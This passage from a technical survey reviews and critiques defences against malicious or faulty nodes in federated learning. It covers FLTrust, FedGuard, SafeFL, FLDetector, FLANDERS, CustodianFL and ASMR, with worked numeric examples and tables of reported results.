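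$$\frac{10+90\cos^2\theta}{10+90\cos\theta}$$

The attackers' best angle is 76 degrees, which reduces this fraction to 0.48, so they can halve the progress in the trusted direction but not reverse it. At the same angle they also push the model sideways by 0.66 of the reference's length, which might be enough for a backdoor.

In practice, good nodes won't agree exactly with the reference, which helps attackers. If the good nodes' cosines are only 0.2, an attacker who knows the reference can send an update at 45 degrees to it and score 0.71, three and a half times a good node's weight. In Cao and colleagues' tests on digits, FLTrust withstood existing attacks with up to 90% malicious nodes. It withstood the adaptive attack with up to roughly 40% to 60% malicious nodes, depending on the dataset.

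Cao and colleagues also state a theorem that bounds the final model's distance from the best one for any number of malicious nodes. It assumes a bowl-shaped error function and root data from the same distribution as the nodes' data. Under the theorem, the distance shrinks in every round by a factor equal to $\sqrt{1-\mu^2/4L^2}$ plus terms proportional to the step size, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. This can't be right as stated, because the factor stays below 1 even when the step size is close to zero and the model hardly moves. The proof uses a lemma that only limits the combined update's error to twice the true gradient's length, even when the reference is perfect. An update in exactly the wrong direction can meet that limit. The case for FLTrust with a malicious majority therefore rests on the geometry of a single round and on the simulations.

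A server that trusts only its own data could also train on that data alone. With 100 digits, this gave an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. A set of examples far too small to train a good model can thus still be enough to judge the nodes' updates.

### Measuring what a model does

The server can also test a node's model by running it on clean examples and measuring its loss. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier rule of this kind, loss-based rejection, which averages only the $K-f$ updates that reduce the loss most. The server therefore has to know $f$, the number of bad nodes. Cao and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the rule, report that it is ineffective in many cases.

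*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require knowing $f$. The server sorts the losses into two clusters, starting from the lowest and the highest value, and averages the models in the low-loss cluster. Suppose the shared model in the five-node example is at (0, 0) and the loss is half the squared distance from (3, 3). Nodes 1 to 4 then have losses of 4.00, 4.04, 4.01 and 3.81, and node 5 has a loss of 169, so the server excludes node 5.

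The method always forms two clusters, even when nobody attacks. Without node 5, it would separate 3.81 from the other three losses and keep only node 4.

Kritharakis and colleagues also sketch why a single honest node can be enough. Suppose the loss on the trusted data, $f_S$, differs from the true expected loss $F$ by at most $\epsilon$ for every model. If the server keeps only the model $w$ with the lowest measured loss, then for any honest node's model $w_h$

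$$F(w)\le f_S(w)+\epsilon\le f_S(w_h)+\epsilon\le F(w_h)+2\epsilon$$

A malicious model can be selected only if it does at least as well on the trusted data as every honest model, so its true loss is at most $2\epsilon$ higher than theirs. More trusted data makes $\epsilon$ smaller. This bound applies to selecting one model, but the tested method averages a cluster. It also limits only the average loss, so a backdoored model that works normally on clean examples can still be selected.

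The simulations used ten nodes, five of them malicious, with similar data on every node. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67.0% without an attack, and clustering kept it between 64.9% and 65.5% under flipped labels, reversed signs and added noise. With the plain mean, accuracy fell to 32% or lower. Multi-Krum did about as well as clustering on CIFAR-10, but with flipped labels on handwritten digits it reached only 49.8%, compared with 98.4% for clustering. Five bad nodes out of ten is more than Krum's guarantee covers. The server also had about 4,000 trusted digits, far more than FLTrust needs, while each node had 6,000.

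### Learning what normal updates look like

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. If it has learned only from normal updates, it should reconstruct unusual ones badly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, train one on updates that the server has collected beforehand. The server then turns each node's squared reconstruction error $e_k$ into an anomaly score and a weight:

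$$A_k=\frac{1+e_k}{1+\min_j e_j},\qquad \text{weight}_k\propto \frac{n_k}{A_k^{2}}$$

If the smallest error is 0, a node with an error of 9 has a score of 10 and keeps 1% of its usual weight, while a node with an error of 0.1 keeps 83%. The reduction in weight therefore depends on the scale of the errors, and an attack that produces only small errors loses little influence. A second version removes every node whose score is above the average. This removes at least one node in every round unless all scores are equal.

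Li and colleagues tested both versions on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 people. Each person was one node, so the differences between nodes were real rather than artificial. The server sampled 20 nodes per round, and 30% of them reversed signs, added noise or trained in the wrong direction. Removing nodes gave nearly the same accuracy as the plain mean without attackers. Under reversed signs, the new methods beat the geometric median by at least 10%. The paper doesn't report false positive or false negative rates.

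To keep the autoencoder small, the server examined only 3,000 numbers from one layer of the model, so it could not have noticed changes confined to other layers. A more basic problem, according to Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, is that the server needs many updates it knows to be good, and these are hard to get.

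Raza and colleagues' own detector learns from a public dataset instead. The server trains a reference model on part of that dataset and records the activity in one of its last layers for each example. A second model, the auditor, learns what this activity normally looks like. The server then runs each node's model on the rest of the public dataset and rejects the node if the auditor flags too large a share of the examples. The dataset must cover every class, and they assume that attackers can't tamper with it.

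### SafeFL: making the reference from past models

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, try to do without clean data. Their method, SafeFL, works as follows:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server sorts the nodes' models into clusters, averages the largest cluster and stores each resulting shared model.
2. It creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them for 15 steps turns one stored model into something close to the model stored 15 rounds later.
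3. In each later round, it measures the loss of every node's model on these examples. SafeFL-CL clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster, while SafeFL-ML keeps the nodes whose loss is no higher than the median.

The artificial examples need not look like the nodes' data, as long as good and bad models have different losses on them. But they come from models the nodes produced, so the server still relies on most nodes being good in the early rounds. If attackers form the largest cluster in those rounds, the artificial examples will reflect their influence. The clustering method in step 1 also matters, since changing it reduced SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy under the trim attack from 100% to 79%.

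The main tests used five image datasets and 100 to 400 nodes, 30% of them malicious. The table shows percentage error rates for CIFAR-10, with the data split as in Cao and colleagues' tests. The paper's columns for false positives and false negatives are evidently swapped, since its accuracy figures are correct only if the columns are exchanged, so the table here exchanges them.

| Attack | FLTrust, good nodes flagged | FLTrust, bad nodes missed | SafeFL-CL, good nodes flagged | SafeFL-CL, bad nodes missed |
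|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | – | 0 | – |
| Trim attack | 15 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Enlarged backdoor | 18 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive attack | 27 | 37 | 6 | 3 |

The enlarged backdoor succeeded 45% of the time under FLTrust here, compared with 2% in Cao and colleagues' test. The higher share of malicious nodes may explain part of the difference. When each node held data from only three classes, SafeFL-CL still classified 92% to 99% of the nodes correctly.

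The reported SafeFL-ML results can't have come from the rule as described. The rule flags half the nodes in every round, so with 30 malicious nodes among 100, it has to flag at least 20 good ones. Its detection accuracy therefore can't exceed 80%, but the paper reports 90% under the trim attack. Without an attack, the limit is about 50%, and the paper reports 94%. This discrepancy makes the rest of the comparison less reliable too.

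### FedGuard: a few shared examples as a probe

Jiang and colleagues' method, FedGuard, still needs a very small amount of clean data. It relies on models usually being more confident about examples they were trained on. The server sends every node the same few clean examples, and each node trains on many copies of them along with its own data. An honest node's model should then be very confident about these examples. Reversing signs, adding noise or training on wrong labels should reduce that confidence.

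The server first trains 100 models of its own on the shared examples, some normally and some with known attacks. It picks one normal model as the reference. For each of the others, it calculates how much its predicted probabilities differ from the reference's, both over all classes and for the correct class alone. The server then trains a simple classifier to separate normal from attacked models by these two numbers, and applies it to the nodes' models in every round.

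Jiang and colleagues simulated 30 nodes, 90% of them malicious, with seven types of attack at once and extremely uneven data. FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, 84.3% on pictures of clothing and 87.3% on traffic signs. Plain averaging without attackers reached 97.3%, 85.9% and 99.2%. FLTrust reached only 27.4%, 46.6% and 0.3%, but it used the same tiny sample as FedGuard, 0.01% of each dataset. For the digits, that is about seven images for ten classes, whereas Cao and colleagues used 100.

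Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the described set-up. In one test, seven of the eight nodes were malicious and the server never accepted any of them, yet the model reached 84.8% accuracy on the digits. The split gave nearly all images of a digit to a single node, so the one honest node would on average have held little more than one digit's worth of images. These images and the seven shared ones should not be enough to recognise ten digits. The actual split may have been less skewed than described.

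The reported error rate counts only malicious nodes that the server accepted, so it doesn't show how many honest nodes the server rejected. The classifier's training and test data also contained the same kinds of attack. An attacker who knows the method could train thoroughly on the seven images while planting a backdoor.

### Honest nodes outside the reference

In the earlier example with one parameter, nine nodes favour the value 0 and the tenth favours 10. With a single parameter, every cosine is 1 or -1, and every accepted update becomes identical to the server's own once the server rescales it. FLTrust is then equivalent to training on the root data alone. If none of the root data favour 10, the model ends at 0, and the server rejects the tenth node whenever the model lies between 0 and 10. Real models have many parameters, so the nodes' updates can also move the model in directions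 that the server's own update does not, but the root data still determine which nodes' updates count.

Cao and colleagues tested this dependence by taking a growing share of the 100 root examples from one class. The table shows the error in per cent. Both datasets have ten classes, so the root examples are balanced when that share is 10%.

| Share of root data from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
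|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 6 | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| 60% | 8 | 13 | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 11 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100% | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

FLTrust tolerates moderate bias in the root data well. But on CIFAR-10, when 80% of the root examples came from one class, the model did no better than guessing, even though every node was honest. Xiao and colleagues found that corrupted root examples slowed training with the attack-resistant version of DRAG, although with 5% of the examples corrupted it was still about as accurate as FLTrust with clean root data.

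Overall error can hide what happens to individual nodes. In Dou and colleagues' tests without attackers, FLTrust rejected 11% to 25% of the honest nodes, depending on the dataset. *FoggyTrust* (2026) attributes such rejections to differences between honest nodes' data and the root data.

The usual way of splitting the data probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) points out that the split Cao and colleagues used gives all nodes in a group the same mix of classes and almost equal amounts of data. Dou and colleagues used the same split in most of their tests. With this split, a node with an unusual mix of classes always has at least one other like it, and nine others when 100 nodes are split into ten groups. Kritharakis and colleagues' nodes were even more alike, so their tests can't show whether an honest node with rare data would end up in the high-loss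 cluster.

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) varied how unevenly classes were distributed across nodes. When the distribution was much more uneven, honest nodes disagreed more with both the reference and the shared validation data, and the server kept fewer of them. Judging each node relative to the others in the same round helped but didn't solve the problem. The acceptance rates don't show whether the server mainly rejected nodes with unusual or small datasets. The paper suggests adapting the threshold to how much the nodes differ, or putting doubtful nodes on probation instead of excluding them permanently.

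## Simulations: checking a node against its own past

A server can also compare a node's updates with the same node's earlier ones. This requires no trusted data, and an honest hospital with unusual patients only has to send updates consistent with its own past ones. But honest updates change from round to round because the shared model changes, so the server has to estimate how much change to expect.

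### Predicting the next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, predict each node's update from its last one. In their set-up, every node takes part in every round and sends the gradient on its own data. When the shared model moves from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, an honest node's gradient $g_k$ changes by

$$g_k^t-g_k^{t-1}=H_k^t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

where $H_k^t$ is the average curvature of the node's error function between the two models. With a single parameter, curvature is just the rate at which the gradient changes. The equation is a form of the mean value theorem and holds exactly for smooth error functions.

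The server can't calculate $H_k^t$ without the node's data. Instead it estimates one curvature $\hat H$ for all nodes with L-BFGS, a standard method that infers curvature from how the combined gradient changed as the shared model moved over the last ten rounds. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server predicts each node's update as $\hat g_k^t=g_k^{t-1}+\hat H(w_t-w_{t-1})$.
2. It measures the Euclidean distance between the prediction and the update that arrives, and divides it by the sum of all nodes' distances.
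3. It averages the results over the last ten rounds to get the node's suspicion score.
4. It tests whether the scores fall into separate groups, by comparing them with random numbers spread evenly over the same range.
5. If they do, it splits the nodes into two clusters by score, removes the cluster with the higher average and restarts the training without those nodes.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and an honest node's gradient is $2(w-3)$, so its data favour $w=3$ and the curvature is 2. The shared model moves from $w=0$ to $w=1$, and the server has estimated the curvature correctly.

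| Node | Sent at $w=0$ | Predicted at $w=1$ | Sent at $w=1$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | -6 | -4 | -4 | 0 |
| Honest at first, then makes up a number | -6 | -4 | -9 | 5 |
| Sends -9 in both rounds | -9 | -7 | -9 | 2 |
| Reverses its gradient in both rounds | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Trains faithfully on wrong data, with gradient $2(w+3)$ | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The last node pulls the model towards -3 instead of 3, yet its updates match the predictions as well as the honest node's do. FLDetector tests whether a node's updates could all come from one fixed dataset, so an attacker who poisons the data once and then follows the training procedure should pass.

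### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that a malicious node's expected suspicion score is higher than an honest node's. Their theorem requires that

- all nodes draw their data independently from the same distribution,
- the server combines updates by federated averaging,
- each node's gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves, and
- the step size is below $1/((N+2)L)$, where $N$ is the number of rounds in the window.

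In the example $L$ is 2, so with a ten-round window the step size must be below 1/24. Moving from 0 to 1 with a gradient of -6 requires a step size of 1/6, four times the limit.

The proof also covers only one kind of attack, in which a node sends its true gradient in one round and reverses its gradient in the next. In the example, that node would send -6 and then 4, missing the prediction by 8. A node that reverses every gradient misses by only 4. That distance is proportional to how far the shared model moved, so it shrinks towards zero as the model settles.

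Identically distributed data matter because the server uses one curvature for every node. Suppose an honest node has the gradient $6(w-3)$. Its error is lowest at the same value as the first node's, but rises more steeply. It sends -18 and then -12, while the server predicts -16 for the second update. The distance is 4, the same as for the node that reverses its gradients. Dou and colleagues attribute FLDetector's uneven results in their retest to heterogeneous data, which make a node's history a poorer guide.

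Zhang and colleagues ran simulations to estimate the false positive and false negative rates, which the theorem doesn't give. A higher expected score for one group doesn't guarantee that the two groups can be separated by their scores.

### Results with 28% malicious nodes

The simulations used handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 with 100 nodes each, and FEMNIST with 300 nodes, each holding one person's handwriting. In all three, 28% of the nodes were malicious, and the server began looking for them in round 50. The simulations tested one untargeted attack and three backdoor attacks. In the scaling attack, malicious nodes train on added copies of their images that carry a trigger and a false label. In the distributed attack, four groups of nodes each plant one part of the trigger. A Little Is Enough also starts from poisoned images, but then trims the updates to keep them within the range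 that robust aggregation rules accept.

On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed no malicious node under any attack or aggregation rule. The table shows the percentage of good nodes it flagged there.

| Attack | Plain mean | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Distributed | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A Little Is Enough | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

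Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust rules keep the combined gradient cleaner, which improves the curvature estimate. FLDetector did worse on CIFAR-10, where under the A Little Is Enough attack it missed 10 of the 28 malicious nodes with the plain mean and two with the median. It flagged about 15% of the good nodes in both cases.

Removing the flagged nodes restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The next table gives results with the median rule, as percentages. The "no attack" models were trained on the good nodes alone.

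| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Same, with FLDetector | Backdoor success, A Little Is Enough | Same, with FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6 | 69.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 65.9 | 95.2 | 1.8 |
| FEMNIST | 64.4 | 14.3 | 63.2 | 59.6 | 1.6 |

FLDetector works much worse without a robust aggregation rule. With the plain mean on MNIST, it missed 3 of the 28 malicious nodes in the scaling attack, and the backdoor still succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% without detection.

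All the detection results come from runs with an attack, so they don't include a false positive rate for a federation of only honest nodes, which is probably the usual case.

### Why FLDetector caught poisoned data

The scaling and distributed attacks normally enlarge the malicious updates, but Zhang and colleagues set the enlargement factor to 1 to make the attacks stealthier. The malicious nodes then sent ordinary gradients computed on poisoned images. FLDetector caught nearly all of these nodes, although by the argument above they should have passed, like the node with gradient $2(w+3)$.

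Two simplified detectors from the same experiments help explain this. One scores nodes only by the length of their updates. The other leaves out the curvature and predicts that each update will equal the node's previous one. The table shows the percentage of nodes that each detector classified correctly with the median rule. A detector that flagged no nodes would classify 72% correctly.

| Dataset and attack | FLDetector | Length only | No curvature |
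|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, scaling | 100 | 90 | 96 |
| FEMNIST, distributed | 100 | 75 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, distributed | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| FEMNIST, A Little Is Enough | 100 | 8 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, A Little Is Enough | 87 | 47 | 81 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the nodes that sent plain gradients of poisoned images could be identified by the length of their updates alone. This is probably because the server started looking for them early, at round 50 of 2,000. A model that has not yet learned the trigger makes large errors on the poisoned images, and large errors produce long gradients. Long gradients also tend to change more between rounds, and FLDetector doesn't divide a node's distance by the length of its update.

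The shared curvature estimate probably added to the effect. Suppose the poisoned node's gradient is $6(w+3)$ instead of $2(w+3)$. As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, the node sends 18 and then 24, but the server predicts 20 for the second update because it uses the good nodes' curvature of 2. The prediction is off by 4 even though the node has trained faithfully on one dataset.

If this explanation is right, FLDetector caught these nodes because their data were unusual, and their updates may have been perfectly consistent. An honest node whose data the model fits badly could get a high score for the same reason.

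The A Little Is Enough attack gives better evidence for the original idea. Trimming gave the malicious updates ordinary lengths, and on FEMNIST the length check flagged mostly good nodes. But trimmed updates are no longer the gradients of any fixed dataset, and on FEMNIST the full prediction classified every node correctly, while the version without curvature classified only 26% correctly.

An attacker can also try to match the predicted update, because a malicious node knows its own past updates, receives every shared model, and can estimate the curvature from its own data. Zhang and colleagues tested a scaling attack that balances the attacker's goal against closeness to the predicted update. FLDetector missed more malicious nodes when the attacker stayed closer to the prediction, but the backdoor then rarely worked. They report this only for CIFAR-10 with the median rule.

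### Attackers that switch on and off

A check against a node's past should be best at detecting changes in behaviour. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, malicious nodes attacked for 50 rounds, behaved normally for 50 and then attacked again. Their average score rose quickly once the attack began, and the server could identify them about ten rounds later. When the attack stopped, their score fell to roughly that of the good nodes.

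A short attack causes two prediction errors, one when it starts and one just after it ends. Suppose the node that sent -9 at $w=1$ returns to honest training and the model moves to $w=2$, where the node's gradient is -2. The server predicts -7 from the earlier -9, so the node's honest update misses the prediction by 5, as the attack did.

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) uses a simpler prediction, a moving average of the node's updates, and compares it with the current update by cosine similarity. The server groups the similarities and flags the smaller group. It also compares nodes with each other and applies an aggregation rule that reverses the change to any parameter when too few nodes agree on the sign of that change. In the main tests, attackers plant a backdoor in every third round. The table shows the backdoor's success rate, in per cent, when 2 of 20 nodes were malicious.

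| Defence in use | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with own past | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Comparison with other nodes | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Both comparisons | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Sign rule alone | 1.3 | 4.7 |

Each part seems to be enough by itself, so the check against a node's past adds little to the others. Tabassum and Wu report no undefended run with 10% malicious nodes for comparison, but with 30%, the backdoor succeeded 100% and 77.5% of the time under the plain mean. They also tried attackers that poison every round, so that their past updates are no cleaner than their current ones. The full system kept the backdoor's success rate below 5% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at 7% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They didn't test the history check separately against these attackers.

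### FLANDERS: forecasting the nodes' models

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, treat the nodes' models as a time series. Their method, FLANDERS, places the models from one round side by side in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one column per node and one row per parameter, and forecasts the next matrix as

$$\hat\Theta_t=A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

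The matrix $A$ describes how parameters influence each other from one round to the next, and $B$ does the same for nodes. The server chooses both to reproduce recent rounds as closely as possible, alternately solving for $A$ with $B$ fixed and for $B$ with $A$ fixed. With one node and one parameter, $A$ and $B$ are single numbers. If the parameter went from 8 to 4, their product is 0.5 and the forecast for the next round is 2.

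A node's anomaly score is the distance between its model and the forecast. The server keeps the $k$ nodes with the lowest scores and passes their models to an aggregation rule. It replaces each rejected model in its records with an earlier one from the same node or with the shared model. Otherwise, a node that sent similar bad models twice in a row would look predictable the second time. Rejection lasts one round, so a node that returns to honest training can contribute again.

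To save computation, the server forecasts only 500 randomly chosen parameters. With 100 nodes, $A$ and $B$ still have 260,000 entries in total, and the server fits them to two past rounds, which supply at most 100,000 numbers. Many different forecasts therefore fit the past equally well, so it is doubtful that FLANDERS learns much about how individual nodes develop.

The main experiments used 100 nodes with uneven data, all taking part in each of 50 rounds. With 20% malicious nodes, FLANDERS found all of them and flagged no honest ones under three of four untargeted attacks, on all four image datasets. Against the fourth, the untargeted attack from Zhang and colleagues' tests, it found 13% of the malicious nodes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 58% on CIFAR-10 and all of them on CIFAR-100. Picking nodes at random would have found 20%, so on the first two datasets the malicious models were often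 closer to the forecast than the honest ones.

With 80% malicious nodes, FLANDERS found every one under all four attacks. On MNIST, the best accuracy during training rose from 11–21% with the plain mean to 75–84% with FLANDERS. On CIFAR-10, it rose from about 10% to about 32%. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that the fourth attack became easier to detect because it is designed to send much more extreme models when malicious nodes are such a large majority, on the assumption that they will get past any defence.

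These detection rates depend on information that a real server wouldn't have. In every reported case, precision (the share of flagged nodes that were malicious) equals recall (the share of malicious nodes that were flagged). That happens only if the number of flagged nodes equals the number of malicious ones, so the server evidently used the correct $k$. Gabrielli and colleagues present the method as not needing this knowledge. They describe a fixed score threshold as an alternative to $k$, but a threshold is unlikely to flag exactly the right number of nodes every time.

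The comparison with FLDetector is also uneven. FLDetector found about 20% of the malicious nodes when 20% of nodes were malicious and 80% when 80% were, which is no better than chance. But Zhang and colleagues had assumed that the same nodes stay malicious, while the attacker in these tests picked new nodes to corrupt in every round. Over a ten-round window, every node was malicious about equally often, so averaging a node's record didn't show whether it was malicious in the current round.

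A malicious majority can also do harm in the first round, before the nodes have any history to check. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend a robust rule such as Krum for that round, but such rules only work when most nodes are good.

They also tested attackers that run the forecast themselves and send the result in place of a trained model. When the attackers guessed wrongly which parameters the server was checking, adding FLANDERS to the plain mean changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. When they knew the parameters, adding FLANDERS lowered accuracy from 78% to 65% on MNIST and from 25% to 10% on CIFAR-10, because the forged models matched the forecast better than the honest ones and the server removed honest nodes. The defence depends on keeping the choice of parameters secret.

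FLANDERS suits cross-silo federations better than phones, as Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge. When a node has no recent record, the server can only measure the node's distance from the shared model. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes FedMAST, a backdoor defence that uses seven kinds of evidence, including a node's history and trajectory. FedMAST also requires each node to keep a stable pseudonym.

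### Checking for an attack before looking for attackers

Most of the methods so far can remove good nodes in rounds when nobody attacks. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this by having the server first check whether an attack is likely and remove nodes only if it is. Han, Wu and colleagues call the method CustodianFL in a 2026 version.

In the first stage, the server calculates the cosine similarity of each node's model to the last shared model and to the node's own model from the previous round. If every similarity is at least 0.5, the server averages all the models as usual. If any is lower, it moves to the second stage and measures each model's distance from the last shared model. It then removes every node whose distance exceeds $\mu+\lambda\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances.

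The first stage compares full models, so the common starting point can hide even a large update. To push the cosine below 0.5, a node has to turn the model by more than 60 degrees, which requires an update at least 87% as long as the shared model. In the five-node example with the shared model at (100, 100), the update would need a length of at least 122, but node 5's update has length 14.

The attacks in the experiments were often drastic, with some malicious nodes replacing their models with random numbers or zeros. With four malicious nodes out of ten, the first stage gave the right answer at least 93% of the time at the 0.5 threshold, in tests with random models and with a backdoor that tries to replace the shared model. To save work, the server checks only the second-to-last layer, which in one network holds 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. An attacker could try to evade the check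 by changing only the other layers.

Han and colleagues call the second stage a "3σ rule", after the convention of treating values more than three standard deviations from the mean as outliers. With their default of ten nodes, that cut-off could never remove a node, because one value among ten can lie at most 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. They found that a cut-off $\lambda=0.5$ standard deviations above the mean worked best, and used it in most tests. For example, if six good nodes lie at distance 1 and four malicious ones at distance 11, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.2. The cut-off is then 7.6 with $\lambda=0.5$ and 20.5 with $\lambda=3$, only the first of which would remove the malicious nodes.

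Such a low cut-off removes many honest nodes after a false alarm. If all nodes are honest and their distances follow a bell curve, about 31% of them lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean. Han and colleagues prove that the chance of removing a good node falls exponentially as $\lambda$ grows, but at $\lambda=0.5$ their bound on that chance is 70%. The first stage therefore provides most of the protection for honest nodes.

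The 2023 version assumes that attackers don't adapt to the defence. To handle attackers that do, the 2026 version replaces both references with an estimate that the server computes from the current round's models using Multi-Krum. The attackers can't see that estimate in advance, but the server no longer compares a node with its own past.

### Proving that the server ran the check

A node that the server has excluded can't normally tell whether the server followed its own rules. CustodianFL therefore has the server publish a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the nodes verify that the server did the calculation correctly without revealing any node's model.

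The proof system works only with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the server first converts all values to fixed-point numbers. It then avoids the hard operations by supplying answers that are easy to check. For a square root, which the distances require, the server supplies a whole number $x$ and proves that

$$x^2\le y\le (x+1)^2$$

If $y$ is 27, it supplies 5, because 27 lies between 25 and 36. For a product of two large matrices, $AB=C$, it multiplies both sides by a random vector $v$ and proves that $A(Bv)=Cv$. A wrong $C$ would almost certainly fail this test, which takes on the order of $n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$ for matrices with $n$ rows.

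A proof is 128 bytes, and a node can check it in 3 milliseconds. A 16-core server took 33 seconds to produce a proof for a small image network and 100 seconds for a larger one, even though the calculation covered only one layer. At 100 seconds per round, the proofs alone would take almost three hours over 100 rounds. Han and colleagues describe this proving time as an obstacle to wider use.

The proof guarantees only that the server's arithmetic is correct. Nodes also need a way to confirm that the server used the models they sent. Even if the server proves that it applied the rule correctly, the rule may have removed an honest hospital with rare data.

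### Trends in reported loss

Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, don't examine updates at all. Each node reports its average training loss $\ell_k^t$ along with its update, and the server calculates the relative change since the previous round:

$$\frac{|\ell_k^t-\ell_k^{t-1}|}{\ell_k^{t-1}+\epsilon}$$

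where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A loss that goes from 0.80 to 0.78 has changed by 2.5%, and one that jumps to 2.40 has changed by 200%. The server flags a node if the change is above an upper threshold, which may indicate an attack. It also flags a node if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may mean that the node isn't really training.

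The server keeps a flagged node in the average but gives it a smaller weight for a fixed number of rounds. If the server flags the node again in that time, the count starts over. Once the count ends, the fault no longer affects the node's weight, whereas in Adaptive Federated Averaging it remains part of the node's Beta reputation score.

The main weakness is that each node reports its own loss, so a malicious node can send any update and report a loss that falls smoothly. The advantage is that the server can calculate the score without seeing individual updates, although it still has to apply a separate weight to each one.

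Honest nodes can also fail the test. In the earlier ten-node example, the plain mean settles at 1, although the tenth node's data favour 10. That node's error is then $\frac12(1-10)^2=40.5$ and stays there even if the node trains correctly. The server would flag the node for stagnation and reduce its weight, which would move the model further from 10 and increase the node's error.

The only experiment used MNIST with five nodes, one of them malicious, for 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 84% with the loss check and 41% with plain federated averaging. Bhaskar and colleagues say the attack alters the reported loss and doesn't directly modify gradients. But federated averaging doesn't use the reported loss, so a false report alone couldn't have lowered its accuracy to 41%. Either the malicious node also did something else or the baseline wasn't plain federated averaging, and without knowing which,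 it is hard to say what the check defended against.

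## Simulations of data faults: telling broken nodes from malicious ones

A server that flags a node still has to decide what to do about it. A hospital with a dirty microscope lens can clean it and rejoin, but an attacker should stay out. Proofs show that no test can tell the two apart in every case, because an attacker can send exactly what an honest node with unusual data would send. Simulations might still reveal signs that distinguish them in common cases, but most aren't designed to find them. *FedRecover* (2022), a method for repairing poisoned models, treats detection as a choice between malicious and benign, which leaves no category for broken nodes. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (2021) simulates both attackers and nodes with noisy data, but filters them with the same clustering step.

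### ASMR: excluding nodes by angle

Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, tested faults and attacks separately and together. Ten simulated nodes trained a network to sort images of bowel-cancer tissue into nine classes. Faulty nodes trained on images with artifacts such as stray blood cells or grease spots. Malicious nodes added random noise to their models or reversed their updates. In each round, the server does the following:

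1. It calculates the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of models.
2. It gives each node a density, which is 1 divided by the node's average distance from the others.
3. It divides the average density of the other nodes by the node's own density. The result is the node's outlier factor.
4. It sorts the outlier factors, finds the largest gap between neighbouring values and excludes every node above the gap.

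In the five-node example, ASMR gives nodes 1 to 4 outlier factors of about 0.8 and node 5 a factor of 3.9, so the server excludes node 5. But there is always a largest gap between factors, so ASMR excludes at least one node even when every node is good. Without node 5, nodes 1 to 4 have factors of 0.62, 2.46, 1.90 and 0.54, and the server excludes nodes 2 and 3.

The experiments could hardly have revealed this problem. In one set-up, three nodes misbehaved in every round. In the other, four of the ten nodes each had a 75% chance of misbehaving in any round, so all ten behaved well in only 0.4% of rounds. The table shows results for the second set-up. Each cell gives the percentage of bad updates the server missed, followed by the percentage of good ones it excluded. CFL is an older method that splits nodes into clusters.

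| Bad nodes | ASMR | CFL | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image artifacts | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 16.7 / 7.1 |
| Added noise | 0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 1.9 | 15.8 / 8.4 |
| Reversed updates | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.7 | 12.3 / 9.6 |
| Mixture of all three | 2.0 / 4.0 | 31.5 / 3.9 | 13.2 / 9.5 |

Multi-Krum excluded three nodes every time, but three was only the average number of bad nodes. When exactly three nodes were bad, it made no mistakes on the mixture, while ASMR missed 4.4% of the bad updates.

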